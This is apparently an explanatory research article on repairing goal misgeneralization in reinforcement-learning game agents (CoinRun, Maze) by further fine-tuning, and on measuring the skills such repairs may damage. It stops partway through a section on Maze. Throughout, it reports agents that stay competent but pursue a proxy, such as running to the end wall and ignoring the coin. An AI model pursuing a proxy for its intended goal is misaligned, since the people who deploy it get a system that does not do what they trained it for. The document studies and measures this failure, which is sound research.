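# When corrective fine-tuning of a trained reinforcement-learning agent damages its performance on levels it does not train on

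## What corrective fine-tuning is and how damage on unseen levels is measured

Corrective fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained agent on data chosen to remove a particular fault. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program, usually a neural network, that learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, takes an action, and collects a numerical reward that its designers have tied to the outcome they want. An agent can score well in training and still have a fault that the training never exposed. In the standard example, from video games, the object that carries the reward is in the same place in every training level, so the agent may learn to go to that place and ignore the object. Nobody notices the fault until the object is moved. The natural fix is to generate levels with the object moved and train the agent on them for a while.

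The repair may damage other skills the agent has learned. Skills in a neural network share weights, so an update made for one input also changes the output on other inputs, an effect researchers call interference. If the new levels no longer require some skill, such as jumping a saw near the end of a level, the new training doesn't correct the agent when that skill gets worse. The agent's score on the new levels still rises, so anyone who watches only that score will correctly conclude that the repair worked but miss any damage to other skills.

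### Policy, critic and PPO

An episode is one play-through of a game level, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Many agents also learn a value function, $V(s)$, which estimates the future reward from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy. The part of the network that computes the policy is called the actor, and the part that computes the value estimate is called the critic. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to be maximised in training as $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, the expected sum of rewards $r_t$ with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. Experiments on the games described below typically set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight.

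The usual training method in these games is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It works in rounds. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps. For each action taken, the program computes an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which measures how much better things went than the critic had predicted. The network then goes over this batch several times, making actions with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely, and the next round starts with fresh data. If $r_t(\theta)$ now stands for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability at the start of the round, PPO maximises the average of

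$$\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely does not increase the objective in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit on how far the policy could change.

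Another way to limit how much the policy changes is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero when the old and new policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they become more different. In the same tests, Schulman and colleagues got average scores between 0.62 and 0.74 with this penalty, somewhat lower than with clipping.

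Neither brake, in this form, protects old skills. Both compare the new policy with the policy at the start of the same round, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one over a long correction. PPO is also on-policy, meaning that it learns only from data the current version of the agent has just produced. If the agent never meets a saw during the correction, its training data for that period contains no saws. The set of situations it meets in training, called its state coverage, depends on both the levels it gets and how it plays them.

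### CoinRun, Maze and the Procgen benchmark

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. Only the coin brings a reward. The episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

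A program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same layout. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, enough for researchers to train on some levels and test on others. Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then scored each agent over 10,000 episodes on unseen levels without further training. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much better on those levels than on unseen ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

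CoinRun later became the first of sixteen games in Procgen, a benchmark built on the same principle and introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions. The benchmark's protocol for testing generalization is to train an agent with PPO on 500 levels for 200 million time steps at the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million at the easy one, and then test it on the full distribution of levels. In Procgen's Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese, the only source of reward. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25.

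Procgen scores are often reported as a normalised return, $(R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with its observations masked out. In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, the reward for reaching the coin, so an agent that sees nothing still finishes about half the levels. An agent that succeeds on 95% of levels therefore has a normalised return of 0.90, and a drop to 93% lowers it to 0.86.

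In relocated-goal levels, the rewarded object is no longer in the place it always had in the original training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created these levels for CoinRun by putting the coin at a random accessible spot. The standard Maze game already places the cheese at random, so they trained agents with the cheese fixed in the upper right corner and tested them on the standard placement. Agents trained with a fixed goal mostly kept heading for its usual place.

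In CoinRun, taking the coin ends the episode, so an agent that takes a coin placed halfway along a level never reaches the rest of it. As the agent learns to stop for the coin, it sees less of the right-hand half of such levels and may get less practice on the hazards there. Moving the coin also makes a level easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the fault, so a score on relocated-goal levels is a poor basis for judging a score on the originals, and vice versa.

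### What a low score afterwards can mean

If a corrected agent does badly on the original levels, the simplest explanation is forgetting, which means that training on one thing has made the agent worse at something else it could do before. For example, the character now dies at a saw that it used to clear.

Plasticity loss is a different condition, a reduced ability to learn from new data. Klein and colleagues proposed a definition meant to cover the competing ones in the literature. Stripped of its provision for deliberate interventions on the weights, it reads

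$$C = c\big(O(\theta)\big) - c\big(O(\theta^{\mathrm{init}})\big),$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the network with its training history, $\theta^{\mathrm{init}}$ are fresh random weights, $O$ trains either of them on the same final task, and $c$ is the error that remains. A positive $C$ means that the network's past has made it a worse learner than a network with no past. Forgetting concerns what the network has kept, and a network may suffer from either condition without the other. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise treats them as separate phenomena within a single set of Atari experiments. After a correction, plasticity loss would show up mainly as a fault that refuses to go away or as a lost skill that is slow to return.

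The agent may also have kept its skills but changed its goal. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Goal misgeneralization is usually the fault that the correction is meant to remove, but a correction can also introduce a new form of it. If the correction levels always have the coin low down and near the start, the agent might return to an ordinary level, dodge every enemy, turn round to search the left-hand side, and run out of time. Its return would be zero, the same as if it had died at the first saw.

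Return alone cannot separate capability failures from goal misgeneralization, so Langosco and colleagues counted each in CoinRun. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without the coin. They also worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, since an agent that ignores the coin still sometimes picks it up. Their formal criterion is whether the agent's path is more likely to come from a policy that pursues a reward or from an unoptimised one. It sorted the cases correctly in a small grid world, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Outcome counts are more practical for a game agent, but after corrective fine-tuning they need a third category for episodes in which the character survives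 and time runs out.

### The relearning test

Even a clear drop in score on the original levels doesn't show whether the network has lost the skill or just stopped using it. The relearning test addresses this by measuring how much retraining on those levels a copy of the corrected agent needs to get back to its old score. If the skill returns after a small fraction of the original training, it was suppressed rather than erased.

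Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trace the use of relearning speed as a measure of forgetting to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory. They contrast it with retention, the score on the old task directly after learning the new one. They trained small networks on two image-sorting tasks in alternation, switching whenever accuracy held at 90% for five steps, and repeated this with four optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes). On handwritten digits, RMSProp retained by far the most accuracy, but plain gradient descent relearned the fastest. On pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimizers, but their relearning speeds still differed. They concluded that work on forgetting between supervised tasks should report both measures. The networks were classifiers, not game agents, but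 the reason for reporting both seems to apply equally well to a corrected agent.

Fast relearning does not prove that an agent retained what it had learned before. A CoinRun agent that had never met a saw might still learn about saws quickly because it already knew the controls, the physics and the look of the game. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controls for this problem in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some copies of the model learned an invented fact, while others saw the same names and answer words equally often but never the fact itself. All copies then trained on unrelated new facts until the first group had partly forgotten the invented one, and finally all of them learned it. Prior learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or roughly 18% of the just under four updates needed for a fact the model had never seen. This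 advantage is real but modest, and it comes from a single model with three training runs and incomplete forgetting.

For a game agent, the matching control would be an agent trained only on levels without saws before it first meets them. If the corrected agent learns to handle saws no faster than this control, the test gives no evidence that the old skill survived. A freshly initialised network is a useful second comparison, because slow relearning might reflect plasticity loss rather than loss of the skill. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a few fine-tuning steps restored skills that had seemed lost in large robot policies trained by imitation. But until someone retrains it, an agent already in use will fail whether the skill is suppressed or erased.

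### Four scores before and four after

To measure both the repair and the damage, a tester needs the agent's scores on original levels and on relocated-goal levels. The tester splits each group into levels the agent has trained on and held-out levels, which the agent never trains on, either before or during the correction.

| | Trained-on levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original levels | Skills on layouts from the first training | Skills on ordinary layouts new to the agent |
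| Relocated-goal levels | Success on the correction levels themselves | Success with a moved goal on new layouts |

The training score of the correction fills only the lower left cell. If that score rises but the one to its right does not, the agent has memorised its correction levels. Memorisation is a serious possibility because a correction set is likely to be small. Cobbe and colleagues found that Procgen agents may need as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In 2020, interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun agent on 100 levels, and it completed 99.96% of those and 61.8% of unseen ones. In the upper row, a fall in both cells points to forgetting or a changed goal. If only the held-out score falls, the agent may have kept routes it had memorised while losing the more general skill.

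Each cell needs a score from before the correction, taken on the same levels. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which studies robot policies, reports every task's result as the change in success relative to the frozen starting policy. The raw scores should appear beside the differences, because a policy that hardly ever succeeded has little to lose, and its small fall can look like good retention.

Extra training can change an agent's held-out score even without a correction. For example, running PPO for another 20 million steps on the original levels might raise or lower the score. To separate this effect from that of the correction, a tester can train a control agent, which starts as a copy of the same agent and trains for equally long with the same settings, but on the original levels instead of those with relocated goals. Subtracting the control's change in score from the corrected agent's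 change gives the part that can be attributed to the correction.

### How many levels, and which failures

Two invented examples show how easily a test can miss real damage. In the first, an agent succeeds on 95% of 1,000 held-out levels before the correction and on 93% of another 1,000 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1000}} \approx 0.011,$$

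or about 1.1 percentage points. A drop of 2 points is less than twice that, so it is barely detectable. With 50,000 levels in each test the standard error shrinks to about 0.15 points and the same drop is unmistakable.

Tests of that size take little computation compared with training. OpenAI's summary of its CoinRun work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives an average episode length of 100 time steps, so 50,000 episodes take around 5 million steps, about 2% of the 256 million that the original agents trained for. Using the same seeds before and after the correction also reduces the standard error. If 3% of the levels turn from success to failure and 1% turn the other way, the standard error on 1,000 levels falls to about 0.6 points. Testing on more levels is not a substitute for more training runs, because it only makes the score of one particular agent more precise,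 and a second run of the same correction with different random numbers may come out differently.

In the second invented example, one kind of hazard appears in 10% of levels. Before the correction, the agent succeeds on 95% of levels, both with and without the hazard. Afterwards, it succeeds on only 60% of levels with the hazard and still on 95% of the others. The average becomes $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 60 = 91.5\%$, a fall of 3.5 points, which could be mistaken for a slight decline across all levels. Measuring success separately on levels with and without the hazard shows that the decline is confined to those with it. A sample of 1,000 levels is enough to show this, because although only about 100 contain the hazard, the success rate on those falls by 35 points, with a standard error of about 5.

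The researchers who trained the 100-level agent also showed how to count failures by hazard. They took another CoinRun agent, trained on freshly generated levels for around 2 billion time steps, and searched one of its middle layers for patterns of activity that responded to particular objects. They found one for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left. They then edited the next layer's weights by hand so that it no longer received the chosen pattern. If $v$ is the direction of the pattern, the edit multiplies the incoming activity by $I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v \rVert^2$, which removes only the component along $v$. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object the character hit.

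| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Agent blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Agent blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Total success fell from 99.3% to about 87% with the first edit and about 94% with the second. Those totals are enough to detect a problem but not to identify it. The breakdown shows that the damage occurred where the researchers intended, with one visible spillover. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies change direction in the game. The edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws, since it died on visible ones far less often than the unedited agent did when the researchers made them invisible (32.2% of levels).

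The researchers edited these agents by hand instead of fine-tuning them, and such an edit is much more targeted than the diffuse change that further training causes. The experiment is still a useful check on the counting method, because the researchers knew in advance which skill they had damaged. Two changes would make it better suited to a corrected agent. The first is to report percentages of the levels that contain the relevant hazard, instead of all levels, which would make the loss of a skill easier to judge. The second is to use test levels with only one kind of hazard each. An agent that dies at an early saw never reaches the enemies behind it, so in mixed levels a large loss in one skill can hide a loss in another.

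## CoinRun and Maze agents trained with the goal in one place

Langosco and colleagues deliberately trained CoinRun agents to have a fault that a correction would need to remove. They trained the agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents chose each action from the current image alone. On levels where the coin was somewhere else, they still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end wall.

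Including varied levels in an agent's original training can prevent this fault, and sometimes very few are enough. There is little direct evidence on whether training on the same levels can repair an already trained agent without harming its performance.

### What the agents learned instead of the coin

An agent that ignores the coin still takes it quite often, because the coin tends to lie on the agent's route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on as many levels and for as many steps as Langosco and colleagues did, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin moved. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a scripted player that ran and jumped to the right at random.

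With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is about twelve standard errors, so it is not chance, but it does not show that the trained agent was aiming for the coin. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived longer and ran into more coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment and made a cleaner comparison. When they made the coin invisible, their agent collected almost the same reward as before.

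The standard agent therefore already succeeds on well above zero percent of relocated-goal levels. A corrected agent that takes the coin in 65% of levels has improved on it by about 6 points, and some of that gain could come from surviving more often.

The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable to find out whether the actor was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being near the end wall, so a correction would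 have to change both.

Corrective fine-tuning might also have to teach the agent to see the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied PPO agents in CoinRun and concluded that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all. An earlier account by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, was less definite. In ordinary levels, one pattern of activity in the network clearly responded to coins. When the coin was moved, several patterns responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the interpretability tools used in that study, commented that the network had learned on the original CoinRun while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which complicates the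 comparison.

If Trinh and colleagues are right, a repair has to change the early layers that process the image. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic share those layers, which also provide the agent's information about saws and enemies. Changing these layers seems more likely to damage the agent's existing skills than training it to pursue a coin that the network already detects, although nobody has compared the two.

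### Random coins in a small share of the training levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents on different mixtures of levels with the coin at the end and levels with the coin placed randomly. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. A reader of the 2021 post, which contained an earlier version of the chart, estimated that the 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third of what it had been without them.

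The reward signal behind this change was weak. Judging by the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested, an agent that ignores the coin fails on about 41% of random-coin levels. If those levels make up 2% of the mixture, it loses about 0.8% of the available reward. That was enough to produce the change over 200 million steps, of which about 4 million would have come from random-coin levels if episodes of both kinds lasted equally long.

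The two versions of the chart differ in how they count capability failures. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco counted both capability failures and runs past the coin on random-coin levels. The same reader noticed that capability failures increased with the share of random coins in training. He guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become competent at the alternative. Alternatively, fetching a coin may put the character in more danger than running past it. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became worse at ordinary levels.

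The published paper counts capability failures on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and separately counts how often the agent runs past the coin on levels where the coin is placed at random.

The other 98% of the levels also affect whether a correction is safe. The agents kept playing these ordinary levels throughout, so they practised every part of a level, right up to the wall, while they learned about the coin. If any skill had begun to decay, they would have lost reward almost at once. A correction that uses only relocated-goal levels lacks this protection.

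### How far the goal has to move

Random placement can also move the goal a short distance on every level, instead of a long distance on a few. In Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese is always in the corner, to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide even in training.

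CoinRun agents needed less variation in the goal's position. Shah and colleagues drew the coin's horizontal position in training from ranges of different widths, each ending at the right-hand edge. Placing coins across the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce agents that coped with coins anywhere. The researchers averaged the results over ten training runs and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes on levels outside the training set. Their agent also had a memory and learned with a different algorithm, V-MPO, so the fault and its prevention do not depend on the details of Langosco and colleagues' PPO agent.

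The contrast may arise because a small error loses much less reward in Maze than in CoinRun. A mouse that goes to the corner and then looks for cheese nearby wastes a few steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 1%. A CoinRun agent that passes a coin and keeps pushing against the wall gets no reward. If so, the useful levels are those on which the old habit loses a lot of reward, whether or not the object has moved far.

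### Finding and repeating the levels that expose the fault

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal definition and a training method based on this idea. It distinguishes the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, from a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. Most levels where the goal has been moved are distinguishing.

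They measure the shortfall as regret. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, with $V(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return under the true goal,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The mouse's regret is zero if it reaches the cheese as fast as possible, and equals the maximum possible return if it sits in the corner while the cheese is elsewhere.

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the mixture is distinguishing and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy earns the best possible return on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this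 one. The proof shows only that this can happen. A small $\alpha$ does not make it certain, since CoinRun agents learned to take the coin from a signal worth less than 1% of the reward.

The alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is largest and the policy is trained to minimise regret on them. If a policy ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the policy has to improve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return on any mixture of the available levels. The guarantee therefore covers the original levels as well as those with the goal moved. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full level and that the adversary finds the worst levels exactly.

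Practical methods approximate the adversary with a buffer, here of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay, the simpler of the two methods tested, alternates between estimating the current policy's regret on newly generated levels and training the policy on levels from the buffer. The buffer keeps only levels with high estimated regret. If one new level in a thousand is distinguishing, fewer than a quarter of batches of 256 will contain one. But once such a level is in the buffer, the agent can train on it repeatedly until it no longer fails. The second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels it replays, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so it can produce many useful levels from one.

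The experiments used three small grid worlds written for the purpose, with mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests but earns reward only for the chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so that hoarding keys wastes time.

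The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, with distinguishing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of training. For comparison, they also trained agents with 0% and 100% distinguishing levels. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero when it was given the best possible return for each level, which the researchers calculated with a path-finding algorithm.

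That information would rarely be available in a real application. The practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return on a distinguishing level by luck, so the estimate was too low, and ACCEL with this estimator did worse than the fixed mixture.

Longer training was a poor substitute for more varied levels. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on a fixed mixture with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually overcame the fault after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million.

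These thresholds are specific to particular games and should not be treated as general rules. In Cheese on a Dish, the agents received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which was meant to bias them toward the dish. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel, even the fixed mixture was fairly robust at small shares. In CoinRun, a 2% share worked, but a smaller one might also work, since Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between zero and 2%.

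The comparison agents trained only on distinguishing levels are the most relevant to corrective fine-tuning. In the two cheese games, they also did well on ordinary levels. Random placement puts the cheese in the corner in only about one level in 169, but a mouse that can find cheese anywhere in a maze can also find it there. In Keys and Chests, the agents trained only on levels with plenty of keys did badly when keys were scarce. They had started from scratch and never learned to manage scarce keys, so they hadn't forgotten how, but their failure shows that an agent can do well on distinguishing levels and still do badly on ordinary ones.

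The practical estimator could in principle also detect forgetting. If an agent starts failing an ordinary level it used to solve, its best past return stays high while its current average return falls. The estimated regret therefore rises, and the level becomes a candidate for more training. This would work only if corrective fine-tuning kept sampling ordinary levels and kept their old scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this on an already trained agent.

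### The missing before-and-after test

All the agents in the prevention experiments trained on varied levels from the start. The results show that a small share of such levels can be enough to teach the intended goal, but they do not show that fine-tuning a finished agent on the same levels would correct its goal and leave it otherwise unchanged. Fine-tuning has to change the goal without damaging skills the agent already has, whereas during the original training the network develops both together.

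No published study appears to have fine-tuned a trained CoinRun or Maze agent on levels with the goal moved and reported its success on held-out original levels before and after. The two-by-two measurement set out above would be simple to make with these agents, but its upper row remains empty. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used feedback from a language model to correct a Maze agent.

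The nearest CoinRun case comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who tested their own proprietary method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The lead authors' company, Aligned AI, has an interest in its success. The researchers wanted to correct the agent without giving it any reward from the new levels. After its ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these with the earlier training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen function instead of the real reward.

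The corrected agent took the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that received no human choice and maximised the average of both candidate functions reached 65.42%. The extra training added only 0.05% to the original 200 million steps. In one recorded level, the corrected agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind.

The experiment does not show whether the extra training harmed performance on the original levels, because Armstrong and colleagues give no score on those levels before or after it. They also have no comparison agent that received the real reward for the same 100,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on ACE. The corrected agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and they do not break these failures down into deaths, time-outs and coins it ran past.

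One of their examples suggests that such a breakdown could reveal whether the corrected agent approaches monsters too readily. The standard agent stayed on the left of a level, away from a group of monsters, while the corrected agent jumped straight to a coin near them. This was sensible because taking the coin ends the episode before the monsters arrive, but it would be a mistake to approach monsters that have no coin beside them.

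### A prediction from the rules of the game

Even without a direct test, the rules of CoinRun give reasons to expect harm. The following untested prediction measures the length of a level from 0 to 1 and assumes that the coin is equally likely to be at any point along it. It also assumes that the corrected agent never dies, always takes the coin and never runs past it. Taking the coin ends the episode, so the agent reaches a point $x$ only if the coin lies further on, which happens with probability $1-x$. The table compares this uniform placement with others.

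| Share of episodes that reach this point | Coin at the end | Coin anywhere | Coin in the first fifth | Coin in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way | 100% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% of the way | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% of the way | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% of the way | 100% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

When the coin can be anywhere in the level, the agent enters the last tenth in 10% of episodes, and on average it then covers half of that stretch. Its episodes are half as long as when the coin is always at the end, so it plays twice as many in the same number of steps. If it moves at a steady speed, the last tenth takes up 1% of its training steps, compared with 10% for an end-of-level coin. When coins appear only in the first fifth of the level, a corrected agent gets no practice on the remaining four fifths.

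A skill the agent practices less will get worse only if updates made for other situations interfere with it, and how much they interfere has to be measured. Saws and enemies also occur early in levels, so the agent may keep its ability to handle them wherever they appear. It would be most likely to lose skills for handling combinations of obstacles that it rarely meets before reaching a coin.

A more direct kind of harm could occur early in the repair, when the agent still runs past coins and does reach the end. PPO adjusts each action by its advantage. In the usual form, which fits the settings that Langosco and colleagues list, the advantage is a decaying sum of surprises:

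$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, and $\delta_t$ is negative when things turn out worse than the critic predicted. With their values of $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the $\delta$ from 20 steps after an action has a weight of 0.35 in that action's advantage, and the $\delta$ from 50 steps after has a weight of 0.07.

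Suppose the agent misses a coin, jumps over a saw and reaches the wall. The critic's estimate is high there, but no reward comes. The penalty is small at first, because the estimate stays high while the agent stands there. Over several rounds of training, the critic's estimate for the wall falls. Reaching the wall is then worse than the critic estimated just before the agent got there, so PPO makes the actions that led to it less likely, including the competent jump over the saw. As the critic also lowers its estimate for the approach to the wall, the penalty spreads to earlier actions.

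The penalty fades once the critic predicts no reward after a missed coin. After that, little in the training favours good play in that part of the level. The objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied (weighted at 0.01 in these experiments), which would push the agent towards more random actions there.

The agent's lack of memory makes this worse. Once a missed coin is off the screen, the agent cannot tell whether the coin is behind it or ahead. The same view can occur in an ordinary level, where jumping over the saw is right, so the agent will apply whatever it learns in one case to the other. In the 2% mixture, such views nearly always led to a coin, which kept the critic's estimate high and the jump worthwhile. An agent with memory, like the one Shah and colleagues used, could learn to treat the two cases differently.

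Accidental successes have the opposite effect. The standard agent takes the coin in about 59% of relocated-goal levels, and if the reward is larger than the critic predicted, PPO strengthens the actions that led to it. Those actions include jumps over any hazards before the coin, but not those beyond it. During a repair, the agent might therefore get better at surviving the early part of a level and worse at surviving the later part.

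An experimenter could test this by correcting copies of the same agent with coins in the first fifth of the level, in the last fifth, or anywhere, and counting deaths by position on held-out original levels. If the argument is right, coins in the first fifth should do the most damage, mainly in the later part of the level. Coins in the last fifth should do much less. Shah and colleagues found that such coins were enough to teach the intended goal, at least to an agent trained on them from the start. Adding ordinary levels to any of the three correction sets should reduce the damage, because the agent would again earn reward for reaching the far end.

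## Changing the goal of a trained agent in Maze and Craftax

A correction can also keep the same levels and change the reward. The agent then keeps practising the skills those levels require, while the new reward pushes it towards the intended goal. When researchers tried this in Maze, the corrected agents pursued the cheese better with no visible loss, but the test would have missed some kinds of loss. Another researcher fine-tuned an agent in Craftax, a larger survival game, to pursue single goals that were already useful in that game, and then looked for the few weights responsible. Copying as little as 0.01% of the weights could change the goal, but the researcher largely did not measure the agent's other skills.

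### A learned reward for a Maze agent

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, El Barj and Sautory reproduced the faulty Maze agents of Langosco and colleagues, with cheese regions of size 1 to 10 in the upper right corner. They paused training after 50 million of a planned 75 million steps of PPO. They then showed 300 recorded episodes, or rollouts, to GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, and asked how the agent might fail in other mazes.

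The agent could not tell the cheese from its location, and 80% of queries returned an answer that included this problem. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for. A sample answer lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and decoy cheeses, and the researchers followed up only the one about location.

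They then recorded 158 rollouts of the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it on them. They formed about 1,800 pairs of rollouts, each from two mazes of the same size, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better rollout in each pair. The model picked the second rollout more often than the first (56% against 43%), so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

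Next, they fitted a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number $\mathcal{R}(s_t, s_{t+1})$ to each move. If these numbers add up to $S_1$ over one rollout and $S_2$ over another, the model's predicted probability that the first is the better one is

$$\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

Fitting adjusts $\mathcal{R}$ until these probabilities match GPT-4 Turbo's choices as well as possible, so moves typical of preferred rollouts get higher rewards. Training then resumed on the original levels, with the cheese still in its region, using the reward

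$$R' = \lambda \mathcal{R} + (1-\lambda) R,$$

where $R$ is the game's own reward. The full method sets $\lambda = 1$, which removes the game's reward altogether. A comparison agent trained for all 75 million steps on the game's reward, so extra training alone cannot explain a difference between the two.

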